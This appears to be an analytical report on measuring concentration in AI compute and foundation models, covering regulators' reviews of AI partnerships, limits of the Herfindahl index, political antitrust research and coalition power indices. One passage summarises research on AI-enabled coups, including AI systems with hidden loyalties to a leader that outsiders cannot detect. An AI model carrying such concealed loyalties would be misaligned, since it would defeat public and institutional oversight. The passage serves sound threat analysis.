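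A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), based on documents the agency compelled companies to provide, examines the terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It gives no market shares because it focuses on those terms. The cloud companies received equity, rights to some of the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The developers received money and discounted computing power, and agreed to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services.

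FTC staff were concerned that the deals could limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it harder for the partner developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about those partners. The report covers only these three partnerships, so it can't show whether such terms are normal or whether developers without them fare worse. All five commissioners voted to publish it, though two dissented in part. It did not recommend enforcement action. Press reports in late 2024 said the FTC had separately opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

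The French competition authority's opinion of June 2024 focuses more on chips. Developers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it hard to use another company's hardware. The authority was also concerned about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, since a supplier that owns part of one customer may have a reason to favour it over others. The opinion's ten recommendations include more public supercomputing, closer scrutiny of minority investments, and using the EU's Digital Markets Act for cloud services that give access to models. In early 2026 the authority opened another inquiry, into chatbots.

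Authorities in Asia have reached broadly similar conclusions, with differences that reflect their countries' position in the industry:

- **Korea.** The Korea Fair Trade Commission's report of December 2024 warns that large companies could use tying, exclusive contracts, partnerships or the hiring of key staff to strengthen their position, and that merger rules may not catch the last two.
- **Japan.** The Japan Fair Trade Commission's report of June 2025 describes active entry and competition in models, alongside heavy dependence on a few suppliers of chips. The authority reportedly inspected Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary in February 2026 over its treatment of customers who use rival clouds.
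- **India.** The Competition Commission of India's study of October 2025 found that most of the Indian start-ups it surveyed build applications on top of other companies' models. It asks companies to check their own AI systems for problems such as algorithms that coordinate prices.

A joint statement by the American, British and European authorities in July 2024 repeats the main concerns about inputs, existing market power and partnerships, but it has no legal force. The more concrete cases have been about distribution. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Meta's rule that kept rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while its own case continued.

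### The missing index for foundation models

None of these inquiries depends on an HHI for foundation models, partly because their legal tests don't require one. In a British market investigation, the CMA asks whether a feature of the market harms competition. A designation under the DMA depends on whether a service is an important gateway with a lasting position. High market shares help answer both questions, but neither law sets an HHI threshold for meeting its test.

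It's also unclear what the shares should count. Revenue leaves out models that people download and run themselves, while downloads leave out most use of ChatGPT. A count of users gives equal weight to someone who asks one question a week and a company that runs thousands of agents. Published indices for models range from about 490 for developers' releases to 2,086 for Du's estimate of paid services, so the choice could determine whether the market appears competitive. The shares also change quickly. In Du's estimates, OpenAI's share fell by nearly half in three years, about as long as the British cloud case took from Ofcom's first notice to the final decision.

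The most serious difficulty is that many of the authorities' concerns are vertical, meaning they involve a supplier and its customer. If Amazon bought all of Anthropic, the index for cloud would not rise, because Anthropic sells no cloud infrastructure. In a market for models where Amazon held 2% and Anthropic 20%, the index would rise by only 80 points. Yet Amazon would gain the power to decide whether Anthropic's rivals could rent its chips, and on what terms.

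Partial ownership can be handled within the HHI framework, at least between competitors. In "Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership" (2000), Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop extended the Cournot model to a company that owns part of a rival. Suppose company $i$ is entitled to a fraction $\beta$ of company $j$'s profit but has no say in how $j$ operates. When $i$ sells more and pushes down the price, it now also bears a fraction $\beta$ of the loss to $j$. It therefore stops expanding sooner, at a margin of:

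$$\frac{P - c_i}{P} = \frac{s_i + \beta s_j}{100\,\varepsilon}$$

Weighting the margins by market share, as before, adds one term to the index:

$$\Delta = \beta s_i s_j$$

Google held a 14% stake in Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court documents that became public in 2025. In the index of compute used by five frontier developers, Google DeepMind has a 25.8% share and Anthropic has 19.4%. The stake would add 0.14 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 70 points, to the index, while a full merger would add 2 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 1,000. This is only an illustration, because the compute they use is not a product they sell in competition with each other.

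The method still misses most of the vertical problem. Microsoft is not one of the five developers, so its stake in OpenAI adds nothing, whatever its size. The formula also omits contracts that commit a developer to one cloud, though such a contract may restrict the developer more than a non-voting shareholder could.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

The CMA examined several AI partnerships between 2023 and 2025 to decide whether they amounted to mergers. British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, which can come from votes, board seats or the company's dependence on an investor. De facto control means determining that policy in practice without owning a majority. A controlling interest normally means more than half of the votes. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger.

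A review requires more than control. At the time of the first four decisions, either the target also needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies needed to supply at least 25% of some product or service between them, with the deal increasing that share.

| Partnership or hiring deal | CMA decision | Finding on control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | no material influence | no merger to review |
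| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft had acquired a business | cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | left open | below the size tests |
| Alphabet (Google) and Anthropic | November 2024 | no material influence | no merger to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | no new merger to review |

The Microsoft–OpenAI case took longest. The CMA began collecting comments in December 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. It concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI when it invested $1 billion in 2019, which was too long ago for the CMA to open a case. It could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

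Computing power was central to whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because if OpenAI could get chips only from Microsoft, Microsoft might be able to dictate OpenAI's strategy without gaining any more votes. But in January 2025 the companies relaxed Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI, leaving Microsoft with the first chance to provide new capacity. In March the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. The CMA stressed that this finding was about its jurisdiction and did not mean that the partnership was harmless to competition.

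The CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, because its stake carried no voting rights and its supply of computing power didn't give it that influence either. The CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies didn't meet the 25% share-of-supply test. Anthropic's revenue has since grown so much that the turnover test would probably not stop a similar investigation today.

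The CMA's Inflection decision went furthest in treating an unusual deal as a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and paid to license its technology, but bought no shares. The CMA ruled that the team and its know-how were a business, which Microsoft had acquired. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and had failed to attract many more. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but found that it had no jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

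Under these decisions, a company may be able to withhold an input from a developer without legally controlling it. A cloud company could supply most of a developer's chips without the relationship counting as a reviewable merger, either because the developer has alternatives or because the relationship began too long ago.

### Contestable models and concentrated inputs

One reading is that these markets are contestable, meaning the threat of new competitors keeps the leaders in check even when their shares are high. The law firm Steptoe points out that cloud has no single monopolist, and that Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba all compete with AWS and Microsoft. The case is stronger for foundation models. xAI trained the largest known model less than two years after it started in 2023. DeepSeek became a serious competitor despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. Customers of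 a platform like OpenRouter can change models very easily, whereas almost nobody changes cloud provider.

The other reading is that new developers still depend on a small group of companies for chips and data centers. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia supplies most of the chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the five, also develop their own models and hold stakes in leading independent developers, so they could have a reason to disadvantage competing developers.

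These readings are compatible because they concern different layers. Nvidia gains when more developers compete to buy its chips, so a long list of new models is not evidence that Nvidia's position is weak. The entrants' success suggests that the companies that own the inputs have not shut them out so far. For example, Google rents chips to Anthropic although Gemini competes with Claude, and SpaceX rents Anthropic an entire data center.

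The history of the partnerships also gives some support to the view that the market is contestable. In 2023 OpenAI relied on Microsoft for nearly all its computing power, but both OpenAI and Anthropic now rent from at least three companies. A single supplier has less control over a developer that rents from three, even if those suppliers' combined share of the world's chips is rising.

The FTC obtained the contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-connected developers and the customers that every cloud company most wants. Their experience is weak evidence of the terms a start-up would get if it needed a few thousand chips during a shortage, and chip rental prices rose in 2026. No authority has published comparable evidence on the terms that smaller developers receive.

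## Why merger thresholds do not register political control

Google, Microsoft and Amazon together owned about 54.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Yet the Herfindahl index for all owners was only about 1,260 to 1,350, well below the 1,800 threshold that US antitrust agencies use for a highly concentrated market. People who worry about political power can fairly question how useful that threshold is to them, but their objection combines several claims, some stronger than others.

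### The older debate

American lawyers were arguing about this long before anyone owned AI chips. Pitofsky (1979), in *The Political Content of Antitrust*, objected to judging mergers on economic grounds alone. Robert Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, gave three political reasons for antitrust law:

- Concentrated economic power might breed antidemocratic pressure.
- A few private people might make decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to develop a new source of energy.
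- Voters would not leave a handful of giant companies alone for long, so the state would end up controlling more of the economy.

Congress had voiced similar fears when it strengthened merger law in 1950. Emanuel Celler, one of the bill's sponsors, read out a report that blamed industrial monopolies for bringing Hitler to power. Pitofsky used such speeches to show what Congress wanted, but admitted that they don't help a court decide whether two particular companies may merge.

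The main reply came from supporters of the consumer-welfare standard, under which only a merger's effect on customers counts. Pitofsky cites a 1965 article in which Robert Bork, the best known of them, objected that a court pursuing political aims would have no clear place to stop before it had broken the economy into tiny firms. Nobody knows how to weigh a slightly greater risk to democracy against slightly lower prices. Two judges acting in good faith could therefore decide the same case differently, and an official could abuse the law to target a company the government dislikes.

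Pitofsky conceded that these worries had merit, and proposed that political concerns should influence general rules, such as how large a merger the law tolerates, but play little part in individual cases. An authority that followed this advice today might set a lower HHI threshold. Companies would know the threshold in advance, which would answer much of the objection about arbitrary enforcement. But lowering the threshold would only make the test stricter, and it still wouldn't measure political control. The consumer-welfare reply gives no reason to treat the thresholds as a political measure either, since its supporters think merger law shouldn't try to measure political power.

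The economist Luigi Zingales revived the concern in "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm" (2017), where he called the loop between economic and political power a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that controlled Florence. The loop's strength depends on factors outside the market, including the independence of courts and prosecutors, the state of the news media and the rules on campaign finance. Two countries with the same HHI could therefore have very different political problems.

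### Mergers and lobbying

Merger thresholds are based on theories of pricing and collusion, so there is no reason to expect political influence to jump when the Herfindahl index passes 1,800. Concentration might still increase influence gradually, in which case a high index would be an indirect warning.

Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, give a reason to expect this. In their model, two companies sell the same product and can pay a regulator for a rule that raises demand for it, for example by keeping out imports. While the companies compete, customers get part of the gain. After a merger, the single company keeps more of it and pays for a stronger rule. Let $M$ be the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the cost of a unit, and let $w$ be the weight the regulator puts on good policy. The strength of the rule before and after the merger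 is:

$$R_{\text{before}} = \frac{4M}{9w - 4} \qquad R_{\text{after}} = \frac{M}{2w - 1}$$

Total spending on lobbying is $wR^2/2$ in both cases. If $M$ and $w$ are both 1, the rule's strength rises from 0.8 to 1 and lobbying spending rises 56%, from 0.32 to 0.5. Spending can fall instead if the two companies were lobbying against each other, because they stop doing so once they merge.

To test the idea, Cowgill and colleagues matched mergers among American companies that publish accounts with federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2017. If two companies each spend $100,000 on lobbying and their merged successor spends $200,000, total spending has not changed. The researchers therefore grouped companies that would eventually merge and added up their lobbying both before and after the merger. This gave about 12,000 groups, most of them a single company that never merged.

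The first design compares each group's lobbying before and after its mergers, controlling for revenue and for trends that affect all groups. The second uses economy-wide waves of mergers, which one company's political plans are unlikely to have caused. The estimates below cover both designs.

| Outcome | Change associated with an average merger |
|---|---|
| Lobbying spending per half-year | up $70,000 to $180,000, or about 15–35% |
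| Campaign contributions per half-year | up $4,000 to $10,000, not always statistically significant |
| Chance of starting a first in-house lobbying operation | up 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points |
| Chance of starting a first committee for campaign contributions | up 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points |

Lobbying increased more when the merging companies were large or in the same industry, as the model predicts. Spending hardly rose in the six months before a merger, so the companies were probably not just lobbying for its approval. But mergers aren't random, and a company expanding into a heavily regulated business might merge and lobby more for that reason alone.

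McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, reached a less worrying conclusion with nearly a million lobbying records from the same years. They found no significant positive relationship between how concentrated an industry was and how concentrated its lobbying was, and in some versions of the analysis the relationship was significantly negative. On average, only about 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 biggest spenders on lobbying. As companies grew, their lobbying grew more slowly than their revenue.

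Both findings can be right, because a merger can increase an industry's total lobbying spending without giving the biggest spenders a larger share of it. Cowgill and colleagues have the better design for finding an effect of concentration because they follow the same companies over time, whereas industries differ in many ways besides concentration. *Democracy for Sale*, from the American Economic Liberties Project, reports that concentration appears to predict more lobbying among internet companies, drug makers and oil and gas producers, but it is an advocacy group's study of three selected industries.

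Lobbying spending is also only an input to influence. An older study of 35 industries by Esty and Caves came closer to testing an index against political results. According to *Enemy of the (democratic) state* (Katic and Mizruchi, 2025), the study found that industries with a higher squared CR4 had more success in passing or blocking bills in Congress. Another researcher found that corporate tax rates were lower when the 100 largest American manufacturers held more of the sector's assets, but two others used different measures and could not confirm the result.

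Katic and Mizruchi studied 120 countries from 1988 to 2010 and found that those with more concentrated economic power were less democratic. The relationship was stronger where companies had political connections or engaged in corruption. Comparisons between countries can't easily separate cause from effect, since an undemocratic government may give its allies control of whole industries. The study also relies on political scientist Robert Dahl's argument that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful. A concentration index gives some information about how a few companies share the resources, but very little about whether they agree.

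Based on these studies, mergers probably lead to more political spending, but none of the studies identifies an HHI at which companies start to control public decisions. The lobbying data also end in 2017. Another $140,000 a year for lobbyists is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. If a government depends on that company's models, the company's influence may not come through lobbyists at all.

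### Growth without a merger

Authorities apply merger thresholds only when companies merge, so the thresholds don't apply to a company that grows by buying chips instead of competitors. The hyperscalers increased their share of world compute from 63% to 71% in less than two years, mainly by buying chips. In Josh You's illustration of what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept outgrowing the industry, their contribution to the world index rises from about 200 points to more than 3,000 in five years, without any deal for a merger authority to review.

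The omission is deliberate. When Congress debated the first American antitrust law in 1890, Senator George Hoar explained that someone who got all the business through superior skill was not a monopolist. Courts have largely followed that principle, and Pitofsky accepted it too. If the only way to prevent a monopoly won by efficiency were government action, American antitrust law would allow the monopoly. This makes sense for a law about prices, because a company that expects to be punished for growing has less reason to improve its products.

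Applying HHI thresholds only to mergers makes less sense for political control. A company with 80% of the world's AI compute could deny it to others, however it acquired that share. Some laws apply without a merger, such as the American ban on monopolising a market by excluding rivals and the British and European rules for powerful digital companies, but none sets a maximum HHI.

Even an actual merger usually gets little scrutiny. Between 2010 and 2019, the US agencies asked for more information about only 2.2% to 3.9% of the mergers companies reported each year, according to figures cited by Cowgill and colleagues.

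### Size and importance

The HHI is calculated from shares, so it would stay the same if every owner's chips tripled. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so an owner that kept a 25% share went from about 1.7 million H100e to 5 million. It contributed 625 points to the index at both dates, although it could do three times as much with its chips.

The index also depends only on the size of each company's share, whatever the product. A company with a quarter of the world's AI compute adds as much to the index as one with a quarter of the world's frozen pizza sales, and the pizza market might well fail the merger test while the compute market passes.

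Pitofsky raised a related problem with mergers between companies that don't compete. If General Motors had bought IBM, the HHIs for cars and computers would both have stayed the same, since neither company had a share of the other's market. More recently, SpaceX's takeover of the AI developer xAI put rockets, satellites and some of the world's largest AI data centers under one management, but presumably added little or nothing to an index of AI compute.

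Pitofsky's other example was a single rich family buying the leading newspaper in each of America's twenty largest cities. Most people would see the political danger, but the index for each city wouldn't change. Readers in Chicago don't switch to a Boston paper when the price goes up, so each city is a separate market. If an analyst instead used a national market in which each of the twenty papers had 1% of readers, the papers' contribution to the index would rise from 20 points to 400. The market would still be far below any threshold if the other papers were small.

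The easiest complaint about merger thresholds to address is that they ignore the total amount of compute and the importance of the market. An analyst can publish the total and each company's holdings beside the index. Governments already use absolute limits to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Assessing a market's importance requires judgment as well as arithmetic, but the index needn't include it because it doesn't change every quarter.

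### One government and several companies

A company-level HHI treats each company as an independent decision-maker. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule one of them within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

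Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order did not require a worldwide withdrawal, but it resulted in one. The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

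The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

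Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order and that its reason for singling out Anthropic was unclear. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

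On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but did not mention Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Every company index counts these two rivals separately, but both were now limiting their best models to customers the government had approved. DW reported that the department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

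None of this would have shown up in an index of compute. Anthropic kept its chips and could use them for other models or for training, so its share of the five frontier developers' compute need not have changed. An index of model usage might even have fallen if customers had moved to smaller competitors, which would have looked like an improvement.

One response is to count companies as a single holder if the same government can direct them, as a country index does. For the five American frontier developers, this would raise the HHI from 2,219 to 10,000. The new figure would be as misleading as the original because it would treat the power to forbid something as the power to direct it, which is much broader. In June the government stopped Anthropic from offering two products, but it did not take over any chips or tell the company what to train.

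The government's legal authority was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic also had some influence. It held daily talks with officials and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), promised to work with the government on standards and releases.

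Even so, a company may obey an order that might not survive in court, because breaking export rules can be very costly and a lawsuit takes much longer than 18 days. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's later framework for reviewing new models is "voluntary" in name only. If that is right, informal pressure could influence some decisions as much as ownership would and have no effect on others.

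### Who controls the votes

The thresholds also stop at the company. They give the same answer whether thousands of shareholders control it or one person does.

Anthropic's planned public share sale is a clear example. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company's seven co-founders will jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to shareholders but no right to profit. Ordinary shareholders will split the other 49.9%, however many shares they own. Amazon and Google are among the companies that hold Anthropic's non-voting stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

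Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own roughly 10% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's report that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of it. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake. That would leave the seven with about 2% of the company, but the special share would still give them a majority of the ordinary votes.

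However, a majority of the votes does not give the founders full control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. The founders must also agree among themselves. If most of them can't, Lichtenberg explains, their share of the votes follows the way the public voted, and they lose that share if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days. Saying that seven people control Anthropic would leave out the trust, which could matter more in a dispute over how to use a powerful model.

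Meta is a simpler case. Its ordinary shares have one vote and its Class B shares have ten. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, which made up about 13.6% of all Meta's shares in 2025. That gives him a share of the votes of about:

$$\frac{10 \times 13.6}{10 \times 13.6 + 86.4} \approx 61\%$$

Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board, and no trust has a competing right to choose its members. Meta owned 11.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which adds 132 points to the ownership index. It would add the same number of points if Zuckerberg sold all his shares to small investors.

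Grouping companies under the people who control them does little to fix this unless one person controls several large holders. Elon Musk, for example, runs both SpaceX and Tesla, but counting the 2.75% of world compute that xAI owned together with Tesla's roughly 0.6% adds only about 3 points to the index.

Calculating an HHI from votes instead of chips doesn't help much either. If Anthropic's public shareholders are all small, the founders' 50.1% of the votes gives an HHI of about 2,510 and an effective number of four holders. Four equal holders would have to bargain, but the founders' special share wins every ordinary vote on its own. Measures of voting power were designed to capture that difference.

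Voting control matters most when a company's managers and owners disagree about a decision. Shareholders don't normally decide who may use a model or what its safety rules should be. But someone who can replace the board can eventually replace the managers, and executives who know this may follow that person's wishes without being told to.

### The case for keeping the index as a warning

Most of these criticisms show that a low HHI is poor evidence of safety, but a high or rising HHI may still be meaningful.

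The HHI is still worth watching, partly because a few companies can coordinate more easily than many. Five companies form 10 pairs that need to agree, while twenty form 190. Pitofsky applied this to politics, arguing that a small group should find it easier to unite behind a political goal, just as it finds it easier to fix prices. He admitted that there was almost no evidence either way. Small companies can also work through trade associations, and Cowgill and colleagues describe research finding that companies in more competitive industries are more likely to lobby this way. Being few therefore probably helps companies most with deals that have to stay secret, where trade associations aren't much use.

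The index is also transparent, because anyone with the shares can repeat the calculation and a company can see in advance what would change the result. The order to Anthropic was neither repeatable nor predictable in this way. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the administration's approach to regulation more generally as broad executive discretion that bypasses ordinary rules. A government that replaced public numbers with private judgements about political danger would have the freedom that critics of political antitrust warn about.

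In a VoxEU article, the researchers who studied mergers and lobbying suggest that merger guidelines might take lobbying power into account directly, and that limits on lobbying and campaign finance could complement antitrust. Such limits seem safer because they apply to every company, whether or not it merges, and don't require officials to predict how much influence a merger will create.

A rising trend in concentration can be useful even though no particular level marks the start of political control. If two developers came to use most of the world's compute, customers and governments would have far fewer alternatives, and this would be clear without a legal threshold. But the rise has to reflect a real change in concentration rather than a revision to the data, such as Epoch AI's correction of its count of Oracle's chips.

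A flat or falling index is much less informative than a rising one, because the number of developers can grow while one pulls far ahead or while all become more dependent on the same government. A sensible authority would treat a rise as a reason to investigate, but would not be reassured by the absence of one.

### When access matters more than shares

Merger thresholds give the weakest warning of the most extreme danger, that a small group might use AI to seize power. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who wanted to take over a country have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. AI systems that could do the work of those soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about systems built to be loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties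 that outsiders can't detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most useful capabilities.

All of these could occur in a market that looks competitive. Suppose ten developers each use 10% of the available compute, so the HHI is 1,000. If one of them secretly trains a much better model and lets only its chief executive and a few colleagues use it without restrictions, the index is still 1,000.

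Compute does limit what such a group could do, since a model needs chips to run on. But a better model may get more useful work out of each chip. If a developer had 5% of the world's compute and got ten times as much work from it as everyone else did from theirs, its share of all the work would be:

$$\frac{5 \times 10}{5 \times 10 + 95} \approx 34\%$$

The company would contribute nearly 1,200 points to the index if shares measured useful work, compared with 25 points when they measure chips. Nobody outside the company could calculate the higher figure without testing the model. For some tasks, such as finding a way into a military network, one model that succeeds may be worth more than any number of models that fail.

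Competition between developers still offers some protection. Rivals with similar models could help detect an attack or defend against it, and their employees could tell the public what was technically possible. That protection depends on how far behind the rivals are and who may use their best systems, and a government can affect both without buying anything. Between Lutnick's second letter and the end of the controls, only the organisations on a list attached to the letter could use Mythos 5.

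## Measuring which coalitions could control AI compute

A voting-power index measures how often adding a holder turns a losing coalition into a winning one. By this measure, the special share planned for Anthropic's founders would have 100% of the power with only 50.1% of the votes. To apply the index to compute, an analyst treats each company's chips as its votes and chooses a quota, the amount a coalition needs to win.

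### Power and share

When six countries founded the European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in its council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. *Voting power*, a post on the website Numbers and Shapes, points out that every weight except Luxembourg's was even. The other five countries could therefore never cast exactly 11 votes for a proposal, so Luxembourg, with 6% of the votes, had no power to change a result.

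A small holder can also have power out of proportion to its size. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* gives the example of five parties in the Scottish Parliament with 47, 46, 17, 16 and 2 seats, where a majority requires 65. The party with 2 seats can turn three losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them, the same number as the party with 16.

### Two ways to count

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published one of the two standard indices in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They wanted to evaluate the division of power in a legislature or committee in advance, from its rules alone, and applied the method to the US Congress. The procedure is:

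1. List every order in which the members could join a coalition.
2. In each order, add up the weights until they reach the quota. The member who gets the total there is pivotal.
3. Divide the number of orders in which a member is pivotal by the number of all orders.

XYZ Homework's *Math in Society* has an example with weights of 6, 4, 3 and 2 and a quota of 8. If the members join in the order of weights 3, 4, 2, 6, the member with weight 2 is pivotal, because it raises the total from 7 to 9, past the quota.

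John Banzhaf, a lawyer, defined the other index in a 1965 article, "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, Banzhaf used it to show that the board of supervisors in Nassau County, New York, had an unfair voting system. Any two of the board's three largest votes made a majority, so its other members could never affect the outcome. Lionel Penrose had devised the same measure in 1946. It ignores the order of joining:

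1. List every winning coalition.
2. In each one, find the critical members, whose departure would make it lose. Each of these is a swing.
3. Divide each member's swings by the total number of swings.

If $\eta_i$ is the number of swings for member $i$, the Banzhaf index is:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_n}$$

The Shapley-Shubik index can use the same list of coalitions. For each winning coalition $S$ in which member $i$ is critical, it counts the orders in which the rest of $S$ joins first, then $i$, then everyone else:

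$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{(|S| - 1)!\,(n - |S|)!}{n!}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of members in the coalition. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* calls the two indices comparable but not equivalent.

### Five developers and a quota of half

Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 put the five frontier developers' combined compute at 6.127 million H100e, so a coalition needs more than 3.0635 million to hold a majority. The table lists all 16 majority coalitions. O stands for OpenAI, D for Google DeepMind, A for Anthropic, M for Meta and S for SpaceXAI.

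| Coalition | Share of the five's compute | Critical members, quota of half | Critical members, quota of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O D | 54.3% | O D | loses |
| O D A | 73.7% | O D | O D A |
| O D M | 70.5% | O D | O D M |
| O D S | 64.3% | O D | loses |
| O A M | 64.1% | O A M | loses |
| O A S | 57.9% | O A S | loses |
| O M S | 54.7% | O M S | loses |
| D A M | 61.5% | D A M | loses |
| D A S | 55.3% | D A S | loses |
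| D M S | 52.1% | D M S | loses |
| O D A M | 90.0% | none | O D |
| O D A S | 83.7% | none | O D A |
| O D M S | 80.6% | none | O D M |
| O A M S | 74.2% | O | O A M S |
| D A M S | 71.6% | D | D A M S |
| All five | 100% | none | none |

With a quota of half, OpenAI and DeepMind have eight swings each and the other three have four each, for a total of 28. OpenAI's Banzhaf index is therefore 8/28, or 28.6%. Its eight swings occur in one coalition of two, six of three and one of four, which correspond to 6, 24 and 6 of the 120 possible orders. OpenAI is therefore pivotal in 36 orders, which gives it a Shapley-Shubik index of 30%.

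| Developer | Share of compute | Banzhaf, half | Shapley-Shubik, half | Banzhaf, two thirds | Shapley-Shubik, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 28.6% | 30.0% | 27.3% | 26.7% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 28.6% | 30.0% | 27.3% | 26.7% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
| Meta | 16.3% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |

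Anthropic has almost twice as much compute as SpaceXAI but no more power at a quota of half, because each can replace the other in every coalition. OpenAI and DeepMind have more power than the others because they are the only pair that can pass half. At a quota of two-thirds, Anthropic has more power than SpaceXAI, because OpenAI and DeepMind can reach the quota by adding Anthropic or Meta but not SpaceXAI.

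The choice between the two indices hardly matters here. They rank the companies identically and never differ by more than 1.4 percentage points.

### The smallest controlling coalition

A simpler measure is the smallest number of holders that together have more than half of the total. Adding holders' shares from largest to smallest until the sum passes half gives this number. Srinivasan and Lee proposed the measure in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017) for blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that no single company is supposed to control. They named it the Nakamoto coefficient, after the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin.

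| Holders | Needed to pass half | Needed to pass two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that own compute | 3 (Google, Microsoft and Amazon, 54.5%) | 5 (71.5%) |
| Five frontier developers | 2 (OpenAI and DeepMind, 54.3%) | 3 (73.7%) |
| Countries where the chips are | 1 (United States, 72%) | 1 |

Srinivasan and Lee used a threshold of 51%, while the University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* uses any share above 50%. The difference doesn't affect any figure in the table.

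The result depends on which holders are counted. The calculation for developers leaves out the Chinese laboratories. Adding the earlier rough estimate of 0.68 million H100e for them would reduce the combined share of OpenAI and DeepMind to 48.9%, so a majority would require three companies. The five American developers together have only 38% of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide, so no coalition among them reaches half of that total.

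Measured by country, both power indices give the United States 100% and China 0%. Srinivasan and Lee found similar concentration by country in Bitcoin. Many separate companies did the computing that keeps its records, but so many were in China that one government crackdown could have affected more than half of the capacity.

They also suggested calculating the coefficient for each essential part of a system and using the lowest. This suits AI, where a developer needs every layer of the supply chain. Nvidia supplies 66% of AI computing power and ASML makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines, so the lowest coefficient is one, even though it takes three companies to own half of the chips. But a coefficient of one can describe different situations. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, buyers would still have a third of the supply, but if ASML stopped selling its most advanced machines,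 buyers would have no other supplier.

### Justifying the quota

A parliament's rules set its quota, the share of votes a coalition needs to pass a measure. Bitcoin's quota follows from its design, because a group with more than half of the computing power can add entries faster than everyone else combined, and so rewrite recent transactions. Owning AI chips gives a company no voting rights, and a group of AI companies gains no comparable power by passing half of the world's compute.

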